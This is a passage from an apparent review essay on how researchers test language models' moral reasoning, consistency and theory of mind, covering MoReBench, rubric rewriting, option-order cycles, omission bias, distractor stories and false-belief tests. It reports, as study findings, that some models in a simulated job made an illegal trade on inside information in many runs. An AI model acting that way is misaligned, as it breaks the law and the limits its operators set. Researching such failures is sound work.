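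The comparison favored people, because for each scenario the researchers chose the best of several human responses but used the first response from each model. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failures in the second less serious. Each coefficient also compares a model with the chosen human responses, so a model's coefficient could fall because the new human responses were better. Unlike the old scenarios, the new ones were absent from the models' training text, used plainer language and contained irrelevant details, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

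The ratings are another difficulty. Ordinary readers decided which response was better, as in earlier studies of moral prose, and Kilov and colleagues accept that style may have influenced them. Raters did not prefer the philosophers' responses to those of other people on any skill. Either moral philosophers are no better at this task, or readers don't notice when they are. On average, about 73% of raters agreed on the better response. This is not far above chance, since if eight raters chose at random, the larger group would average about 64% of them.

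The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated both experiments with newer ones. The results are still a good reason to distrust tests that use only tidy dilemmas, because a high score on those is weak evidence that a model would notice the moral problem in a messy account.

### Grading the reasoning against a rubric

One way to avoid relying on readers' preferences is to have experts write down beforehand what a good analysis should contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria) for each of 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others an AI system has to decide how to act, for example whether to bend reporting rules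 to get scarce medicine to sick children.

The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, each with a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for something essential. An answer earns points equal to a criterion's weight, ignoring the sign, when it does something desirable or avoids a fault. Its score is the share of the available points it earns. If a rubric has criteria weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the fault earns 6 of 8 points, or 75%. Another language model marks whether an answer meets each criterion.

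Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics measured quality of reasoning. Experts wrote weak, medium and strong analyses of 30 scenarios, and the rubrics gave them significantly different scores. Strong analyses that reached opposite conclusions scored about the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This is an advantage over tests of verdicts, since the rubrics credit good reasoning whichever side it supports.

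The main results concern models' *thinking traces*, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, which is available only as a summary for some commercial models. Models satisfied about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but about half of those on identifying considerations or helping the user to decide. They did worst at integrating considerations and justifying trade-offs, where the published scores average 47.9%, although the paper's text gives the average as 41.5%. GPT-5 satisfied 51.5% of these criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 43.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9%. A Qwen3 model scored highest, at 65.1%.

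Chiu and colleagues told models to reason within a particular moral theory. The models averaged about 65% on utilitarianism and Kantian ethics and 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. This matters for pluralism because a model that reasons well within one moral outlook may reason less well within another, even when a user asks for it.

Scores on MoReBench had almost no correlation with scores for mathematics, coding, general reasoning or user preference (between −0.25 and 0.22). Moral reasoning might therefore not share the strong common factor that researchers have found in other benchmarks. But Chiu and colleagues tested only 14 models, so a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation above 0.6.

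The weak correlations may also reflect the researchers' choice to grade reasoning traces. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 noted only that it should give a balanced analysis with practical solutions. The note earned little credit for helpfulness, but it was only a plan for the answer. A low score on a trace may mean only that the model wrote down little of its reasoning.

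The experts' own analyses, which were strong and about 500 words each, fell well short of a perfect score, so a model that misses many of the criteria may be reasoning no worse than a philosopher with limited space.

### When models write the rubrics

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench underestimates models because the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote an analysis, and a sensible analysis leaves some of those points out. Lazar had also worked on the experiments with Kilov.

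They therefore asked models to write rubrics of at least 20 criteria each for 100 of the scenarios. A judge model then checked how many of the philosophers' criteria each rubric covered. The table compares these results with the scores of the models' ordinary answers to the same scenarios.

| Model | Coverage by its own rubric | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
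| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The leading models evidently know of many considerations that they leave out of their answers, so omitting a point is weak evidence that a model is unaware of it.

Zhu and Lazar also found that models' rubrics contained considerations the philosophers had missed. Across 100 scenarios, they counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. One scenario concerns a music journalist deciding whether to write about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's rubric included the possibility that the journalist's lifelong love of the band would bias him, while the philosophers' rubric included the possibilities that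 the other members were blameless and that another journalist would write the article anyway.

The criteria found only in models' rubrics were often about how to present an analysis. For example, 816 of them were for connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and 597 were for giving a balanced account of the dilemma. The counts were nearly equal for consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 criteria found only in models' rubrics and 917 only in the philosophers'. Models also wrote longer rubrics. On one sample of scenarios, GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 criteria and the philosophers about 23.

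### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

Zhu and Lazar also object that many human criteria were too specific. The instructions for MoReBench called for criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. In a scenario about a patient reluctant to take medication, one criterion required the answer to say that refusing would leave the therapist with no clear way forward. A thoughtful answer could easily omit that. The rewritten criterion requires the answer to discuss the practical implications of declining the medication, including how that would affect treatment and future care.

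GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together rewrote 44% of the criteria in this way. When the researchers regraded the same answers, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, and nearly all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria.

This shows that wording strongly affected the original scores. It is less clear how much of the gain corrects a mistake. GPT-5.4, which chose the criteria to rewrite, was the strictest of the three judges the researchers compared. On a sample of 100 scenarios, all three agreed in rejecting only 23.8% of the human criteria. Language models also wrote the new criteria, approved them and graded the answers. Zhu and Lazar do not report asking the philosophers whether the new criteria kept what mattered in the old ones.

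Making a criterion more general can also stop it from testing the reasoning it was meant to test. In one scenario, a research leader has to decide whether to retract a paper against its first author's wishes. The philosophers' criterion required an answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affected the reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2's corresponding criterion required only that the answer acknowledge the legal risks. The judge decided that the same answer failed the first and met the second. Zhu and Lazar reasonably object that the philosophers' criterion combines two demands, when each criterion was supposed to test one thing. But DeepSeek's criterion leaves out the demand that the answer explain how it weighed the legal consequences.

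### Does listing considerations show weighing?

Llama 3.2 3B has only about three billion parameters, yet its lists covered 81.2% of the philosophers' criteria. Llama 3.1 8B covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coverage varied by less than 8 points across the seven models, while the scores of their ordinary answers varied by more than 18. Listing considerations is therefore a poor test for telling models apart.

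Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know the relevant considerations and have more trouble organising them into an analysis. That may be right, but the measure was lenient. A model's list received credit if any item made the same underlying point as the philosopher's criterion, even as a fault to avoid. A list of 20 or more items offers many chances for a match, and some items, such as considering everyone affected, would suit almost any dilemma. In a separate comparison of all 500 public scenarios using text similarity, only 53.5% of the philosophers' considerations had a close match in the models' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar warn that this method can miss matches in meaning, so the true figure could be higher.

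As a control, researchers could compare the philosophers' criteria for one dilemma with a model's list for a different one. If the mismatched list still covered 60% of the criteria, most of the 81.2% would reflect generic advice. If it covered 10%, the small model's success would be much better evidence that it had identified what mattered in the case. Zhu and Lazar do not report such a control.

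Even a perfect list of considerations would not show that a model can weigh them. Models in the potemkin experiment misused many concepts they had defined correctly, and a list of considerations may be similarly weak evidence. A model could list the legal risk, the duty to correct the scientific record and the first author's interests, then choose a recommendation at random and still meet every criterion that required only a mention.

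Zhu and Lazar claim that the higher scores after rewriting are evidence that models can weigh conflicting considerations. They acknowledge that rubrics cannot properly test whether a recommendation follows from that weighing. They also acknowledge that their results don't settle whether a model judges for the right reasons, which leaves open whether it is morally competent. Their evidence that models can name considerations is much stronger than their evidence that models can weigh them.

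A more direct test would keep the considerations the same and change the strength of one. In the retraction case, the legal risk might be a stern letter in one version and a ruinous lawsuit in another. Good answers would mention the risk in both versions but advise more caution in the second. This test uses the method of swapped details, proposed by Haas and colleagues, to examine how a model weighs considerations.

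Wasson and colleagues test a more basic requirement. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, because otherwise nobody could rank the three by how wrong they are. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in cases involving seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. They grouped the comparisons into 12 sets per model, 60 in all. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. The model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets.

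Wasson and colleagues emphasise that these rankings were unstable and often changed when the order of the two options was reversed. But seven violations make 21 pairs, and random choices between them would form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. The models' choices therefore had considerable structure. That structure need not be moral, as they point out, because a process that ignored moral content could also produce a ranking. They also took each choice from the probabilities of the model's first token, before it could write out any reasoning, so the experiment does not show how well a model weighs the same violations after deliberating.

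## Do a model's moral judgements hold steady and carry over into action?

A model may advise someone to tell a dying relative the truth and then, when the question comes in different words, advise them to lie. The first answer might be well reasoned, but a reader who saw only that answer could not tell whether the model has a settled way of judging such cases. For that, the reader would need to see how its answers to many related questions fit together. A stable capacity for moral judgement would meet three requirements:

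- The verdict stays the same when a morally irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options.
- The verdict changes when a relevant detail changes enough, such as how many people a lie would hurt.
- When the model judges which of two wrongs is worse, its judgements don't form a cycle.

Researchers can check all of these without deciding which verdicts are right, which helps when cultures and professions disagree.

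### A cycle among three values

Wasson and colleagues illustrate a cycle with a model that has to choose between three military targets. Attacking any of the three would help the operation equally, but each attack would also do a different kind of harm. Attacking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, which violates care for people's feelings. Attacking B would destroy an ally's tank, which violates loyalty, and attacking C would destroy a religious site, which violates sanctity.

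Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. To rank the attacks by wrongness, we would have to give each one a number *w* such that

w(A) > w(B) > w(C) > w(A)

This is impossible, because w(A) would have to be greater than itself. If a model with these judgements had chosen A, it would switch to B as the lesser wrong, then to C, then back to A. It might defend each switch well, so a reader who saw only one switch would notice nothing odd.

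In their experiment with seven moral principles, the researchers gave five models the options in both orders at six levels of severity. In 26 of these 30 comparisons, reversing the options changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its judgements that prevented a ranking. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but as the second least serious when the options were reversed. A model that tended to choose whichever option came first could produce reversals like this.

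Averaging can hide the problem. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. An invented example shows how this can happen. The figures are the probabilities that a model gives each judgement:

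| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% |

Each order produces a cycle, but the averages rank A worst, then B, then C. Averaging is a sensible way to cancel a preference for the first option, so this ranking may reflect a real tendency. But someone who asks for advice usually asks once, with the options in one order, and may get an answer that contradicts the average.

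### A preference for doing nothing

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' judgements.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same problems to look for more systematic biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes their four studies. The first compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans. On nine problems about cooperation, such as saving water in a drought, the models gave more altruistic answers than people. But on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, they preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when the question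 was reworded so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. Cheung told 404 Media that the bias towards "no" was surprising because people don't show it.

Both biases reappeared in a study with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in another that used everyday conflicts from Reddit. The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong biases, but the version with only pre-training and one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that post-training for chat caused the biases, at least in Llama. A model's advice to do nothing may therefore reflect a general tendency towards caution more than the details of the case.

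Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, extended the work to 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who opposes killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". If a model answers "no" both times, the deer is killed only in the version where the friend was already about to do it.

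The eight models answered "no" to both questions in between 6% and 55% of pairs. Random answers would produce two "no"s in 25% of pairs and two "yes"es in another 25%. Gemma 3 12B gave two "no"s in 55% of pairs but two "yes"es in only 1%, so its answers were not just random. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave two "no"s least often, but it gave two "yes"es in 23% of pairs. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model gave two "no"s less often than the smaller one.

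These rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Double "no"s averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. "No" is also always the answer for inaction, so the design cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

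The test also relies on a disputed moral claim, that the difference between acting and not acting is irrelevant. Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one, and someone with that view might consistently refuse to intervene in either version. This objection does not apply to the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, since nobody thinks the word itself matters morally.

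Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the average rate of double "no"s, while asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased the rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model begins with a cautious answer, it may use its later reasoning to justify that answer.

### Irrelevant stories before a moral question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrelated emotional experience affects a model's moral judgement. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers put each story before a moral question, and in one set of questions they joined the two with the word "Later".

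In that set, the model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured how likely it was to choose the action that followed a common moral rule:

p(follows the rule) ÷ [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

For Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average, even though the right choice was clear. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered it for this model. Across the four models tested, unpleasant stories lowered it at most a little over 10 points further than neutral ones did. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from the presence of a story rather than its emotional tone.

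Tone mattered more when Qwen3-4B judged other people's behaviour. It was over 20 points more likely to call an action wrong with an unpleasant story than with no story, and over 15 points more likely than with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, often showed no significant change. Images had much weaker effects than stories, shifting judgements by under 2 points on average.

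Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect in clear-cut cases but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen reasoned that a story about an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could affect the user's decision. It was predicting what someone would do after such an experience rather than judging what they should do. A model trained to continue text might easily confuse the two.

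People may be no steadier than the models. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics dispute some of this research. Nobody gave people the same stories and questions as the models, so the experiment on the models cannot show whether they were more easily swayed than people.

### Four structural properties

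*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tests nine models in three simulated jobs where they have to act. In the first, the model detects a chemical leak at an industrial site. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, the model gives technical support to a confused elderly customer and can recommend a more expensive plan. In the third, a customer asks how a financial service uses personal data, and the model can answer or just link to the policy.

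The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times and measured four properties:

- **Verdict stability:** the model takes an action about equally often whatever the wording.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, such as the harm from the leak, the rate at which it takes the action moves in one direction or stays level.
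- **Decisiveness:** the model nearly always makes the same choice at the same level of stakes. If it takes the action with probability *p*, its score at that level is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50% and 0.64 when p is 90%.
- **Pareto viability:** when new information makes everyone involved prefer one option, and those in charge permit it, the model chooses that option.

The combined score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any one of them makes it zero. A system that followed a rigid rule of never acting would score perfectly on the first three properties. But the new information favours acting in half the cases and not acting in the other half, so the system would choose correctly only half the time. That counts as zero for Pareto viability, so its combined score would also be zero.

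The models' average combined scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording a scenario changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points between wordings. These are the largest gaps at any one level of stakes. A model that changes its choice as the stakes rise can have a huge gap at one level and small gaps at the others if rewording slightly shifts the point where it switches.

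Most models responded to rising stakes in an orderly way, with only 5 of the 27 monotonicity scores below 0.9. In the customer-support job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost little and 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. This is evidence that the model's choice depended on something morally relevant.

But a high score in one job did not predict a high score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial service. On the financial service, Claude nearly always disclosed the information and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld it, yet both scored about 0.8, because the score measures consistency, whichever option a model usually chooses. Claude lost points because it still disclosed the information after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Three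 jobs are too few to show how well a model would do in general.

### A more favourable result

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether models can still identify the morally relevant features of a case despite distractions. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 short moral cases covering personal, professional and wider social life. The researchers then added stories from Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier chat. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the relevant features of each case with and without these additions.

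To compare the lists, the researchers converted them into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Lists for the clean and noisy versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The measure can also detect failure, since Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much weaker model, scored close to or below the range for unrelated cases in several conditions.

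The lists depended on the case, since scores were lower for unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could appear stable by giving generic answers, but a model that gave the same list for every case would also score highly on unrelated ones. Measuring how much the noise changed the lists would also require knowing how similar two lists are when a model sees the same clean case twice. The noise also changed the number of features in most comparisons. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, but accept that their measure may have missed some changes in moral content.

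### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things and compared different kinds of output:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wasson and colleagues | Order of two options | Which violation is worse |
| Lee and colleagues | What happens if nobody acts | Pairs of yes-or-no answers |
| Shaw and colleagues | An unrelated story or image | Choices and verdicts |
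| *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* | Wording, stakes and permission | Actions in simulated jobs |
| Kilov and colleagues | Unrelated stories, details and chats | Lists of relevant features |

Shaw and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Kilov and colleagues. Both used the same distracting stories, so the choice of stories cannot explain the difference. But Kilov and colleagues used more capable models and had them reason at length. Shaw and colleagues usually had their models answer without reasoning, and three of the four model families they tested had only three or four billion parameters. Their own results suggest that reasoning makes a difference.

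The studies also collected different kinds of answers. A model can list the same considerations every time and still change its verdict, because the verdict depends on how much weight each consideration gets. Suppose a model chooses an option with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the total weight in favour of the option minus the weight against it. If the considerations are nearly balanced, reweighting the same list so that *d* rises from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62%. If they clearly favour the option, raising *d* from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

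This would explain why Lee and colleagues found more double "no"s in scenarios that divide moral theories. It doesn't easily explain Llama's large shift in clear-cut cases, unless cases that seem clear to people are not clear to a small model. Researchers could test the explanation by asking the eight larger models for verdicts as well as lists, with the same distractions and amount of reasoning.

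### From judgement to conduct

Moral judgement is an imperfect guide to conduct even in people. Augusto Blasi's 1980 review, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, found that people's moral reasoning was generally related to their behaviour, but the evidence was stronger for some behaviour, such as delinquency, than for honesty and altruism.

Even experts' moral views may be poor predictors of what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists and other professors in the United States for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their previous evening meal, about the same share as among the professors overall.

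When a model's choices don't match its stated values, the cause is probably different from the usual human one. A professor who thinks eating meat is wrong may still eat a burger out of hunger and enjoyment, but a model faces no such temptation when it answers a question. The mismatch may arise because questions about values and requests to act resemble different kinds of training text. Earlier experiments on self-modelling also found that models predict their own habits poorly, so their statements about their values may be no more reliable than those predictions.

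*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values models stated with the actions they chose across cultural and social scenarios. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an alignment rate of 0.653, while rates for GPT-3.5-turbo were mostly below 0.25. Both models are old, and later studies have looked for the same gap with different methods.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Models first chose the action that best fitted a given value, then answered as a person who strongly endorsed that value. On questions they had answered correctly the first time, accuracy fell by up to 10% when they played the person. Part of this fall could be due to chance, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would average only 95% when retrying questions it had got right. The experiment tested how well models play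 someone else, which may differ from how they follow values they present as their own.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often failed to match the values, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more than intervening in the reasoning did. A model's statement of a principle is therefore weak evidence that its next message will follow it.

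These studies count a chosen answer or a piece of dialogue as an action. In a simulated job, a model's conduct can also depend on its settings, and asking the model about its values would not reveal this. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports a simulation in which a model could make an illegal trade using inside information. The researchers ran it 300 times for each of seven models at each of 11 sampling temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature, while Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in 59% to 76% of runs. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53% at 0.6.

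## When does a failed test show that a capacity is missing?

A failed test is strong evidence that a capacity is missing only if a system with the capacity would probably have passed. Models misuse concepts they have defined correctly, and some reverse their moral rankings when a researcher swaps the options. Inferring from these failures that a model lacks a capacity needs as much care as inferring from a good sonnet that it understands regret.

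Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a model has some capacity, and that a model without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the capacity would fail only 5% of the time, a failure should lower the reader's confidence to 5%. But if the test is so awkward that a model with the capacity would fail 60% of the time, the same failure should lower it only to about 39%.

### What else a test demands

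An *auxiliary demand* is something a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can make verbs agree with their subjects. She could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", number them 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. To answer, the model has to compare the sentences, judge their grammar explicitly and turn that judgement into a number. It might fail at this even if it would almost never write "every child have". She could instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did, so that the model doesn't have to judge grammar at all.

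In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it direct questions. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, the probabilities often gave better results across several datasets and model sizes. Hu and Frank concluded that the questions added a demand unrelated to the grammar they were testing. The models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

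For Millière and Rathkopf, an auxiliary demand must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the capacity in question. Zhu and Lazar objected to MoReBench on similar grounds, since models asked for a list could name considerations that they left out of their essays.

A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering, like a student who can solve a problem on paper but not in her head. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can process a text for more or fewer internal steps before it answers. One task was to complete a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars because something was too big for the old ones. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps, but "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.

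A network can also fail a test because one of its processes interferes with another. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 had already formed a general circuit for the task while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new sums. Anyone who saw only those results would have wrongly concluded that it had no general method.

### Fair comparisons with people

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish competence from performance. A machine may do worse than people because it lacks an ability they have, or because the test hinders it more than it hinders them.

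Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than people had faced.

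Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of ignoring such obstacles *auxiliary oversight*. They think researchers often ask whether good scores overstate a model's ability, but seldom whether bad scores understate it. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit machines with human qualities too easily. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial".

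Auxiliary oversight is one of two kinds of anthropocentric bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe. The other, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's success because the model uses a different method from people. They argue that a model that has learnt a general way to add can add, however strange its method, while one that looks up memorised sums cannot. A critic might reply that human thought is the right standard because people are the only clear example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point. But they say that if a capacity had to work in a model as it does in a brain, models would lack it by definition and experiments would be pointless.

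Researchers can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) gave seven models and 400 people 40 questions about short texts. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The researchers asked each question three times, with and without an instruction to answer in one word. As a group, the models did no better than guessing, although GPT-4 was right 83% of the time. People were mostly right and rarely changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

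The test is hard to dismiss as unfair, because it used common words, gave people the same questions, and didn't ask for judgements about grammar. Some of the models' mistakes were also very odd. Gemini was told that John had read to "himself, Anthony and Franck", but answered that it couldn't tell whether anyone had read to Franck. One reason it gave was that it hadn't been told what John was reading.

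But the conclusion is broader than the evidence. Asking for one word multiplied the models' odds of a correct answer by about 2.8 and had no clear effect on people, so the models' failures depended partly on the form of the answer. The researchers marked only the first relevant part of these short replies, which may explain some of the gain. Only 51 of the 400 people got everything right, but the researchers attributed people's mistakes to processing limits and different readings of the sentences, while taking the models' mistakes as a sign that the models did not understand. *Language Models as Models of Language* warns against excusing human errors in this way while expecting near-perfect scores from models. Treating both equally would probably narrow the gap between people and models in this experiment, but not close it. Nobody appears to have given the same questions to newer models.

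### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Adu puts a flower in a chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Anyone who keeps track of Adu's belief will say that he is going to look in the chest.

Michal Kosinski reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) that models in OpenAI's GPT family solved standard stories like this about as often as young children do. He argued that the ability had emerged from training on language. He inferred a broad capacity from success at one kind of story, and the models may have read many versions of that story.

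Ullman had replied to an early version of this work in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to the tests that people find easy to follow, such as making a container transparent so that the character can see what is inside. A version of GPT-3 that passed the original tests failed the altered ones, and he concluded that it did not really understand the principle behind the tests.

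Ullman's result seriously weakens the argument from success, because a model that had only learnt how these stories usually end would pass the originals and fail the altered versions. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability to track beliefs, because a familiar ending might override that ability, much as memorised sums spoiled the addition network's answers.

With a wider range of tests, a single familiar or awkward story can't explain all of a model's good or bad scores. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a broad set of theory-of-mind tests. Other studies from that time found that success varied by test and model. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) found that most models did worse than children aged seven to ten on some tests, while Street and colleagues (2024)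 found that GPT-4 performed at or near adult level on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Trott and colleagues (2026) tested 41 openly available models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character would know.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) applied Ullman's alterations to new stories, since recent models might have read his. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four reason at length before they answer, but the researchers could switch off Claude's reasoning. Claude got full marks on five of the seven altered stories they scored when it reasoned, and 70% of the marks on those five when it didn't.

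In one story, Jake packs toys into a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude replied that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. The correction suggests that the first mistake wasn't because Claude was completely unable to follow the story, though it may have changed its answer partly because the question sounded like doubt.

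De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. On this view, the failures Ullman found showed that the ability was easily disturbed, not that it was absent. The evidence for this is limited, because the study had only one story for each alteration and Claude without reasoning is not the same as a model that was never trained to reason.

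Almost every model failed the other two stories. In one, Adu leaves the flower *on* the chest and Lin moves it *onto* the suitcase, so Adu can see it as soon as he comes back. No model earned any marks on this one. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people picture the room, while a model has to work out from the words that the flower is visible.

Another possible explanation is that models have learnt to expect a false belief. Claude called this story a "classic false belief task" before getting it wrong. De Haan and colleagues also report results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which asked some questions about characters with false beliefs and others about characters whose beliefs were true:

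| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 27.5% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The high score in the middle column does not show that o1-preview had mastered the task, because a model that answered as if everyone were mistaken would also score 100% there. The last column suggests that o1-preview often did this. QwQ, which also reasons before it answers, had the opposite tendency.

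The stories may also be flawed. Someone could reasonably say that Adu expects to find the flower on the chest until he looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues do not report giving the new stories to people, so we don't know how trivial these alterations are.

If theory of mind is a capacity that should show itself across many tasks, reliability is part of it. An ability that disappears when the box in a story is made transparent is much narrower than theory of mind. But a model that follows characters' beliefs in all but a few stories is also different from one that can't follow them at all, and saying that both have "no theory of mind" would leave out that difference.

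### One model, two scores

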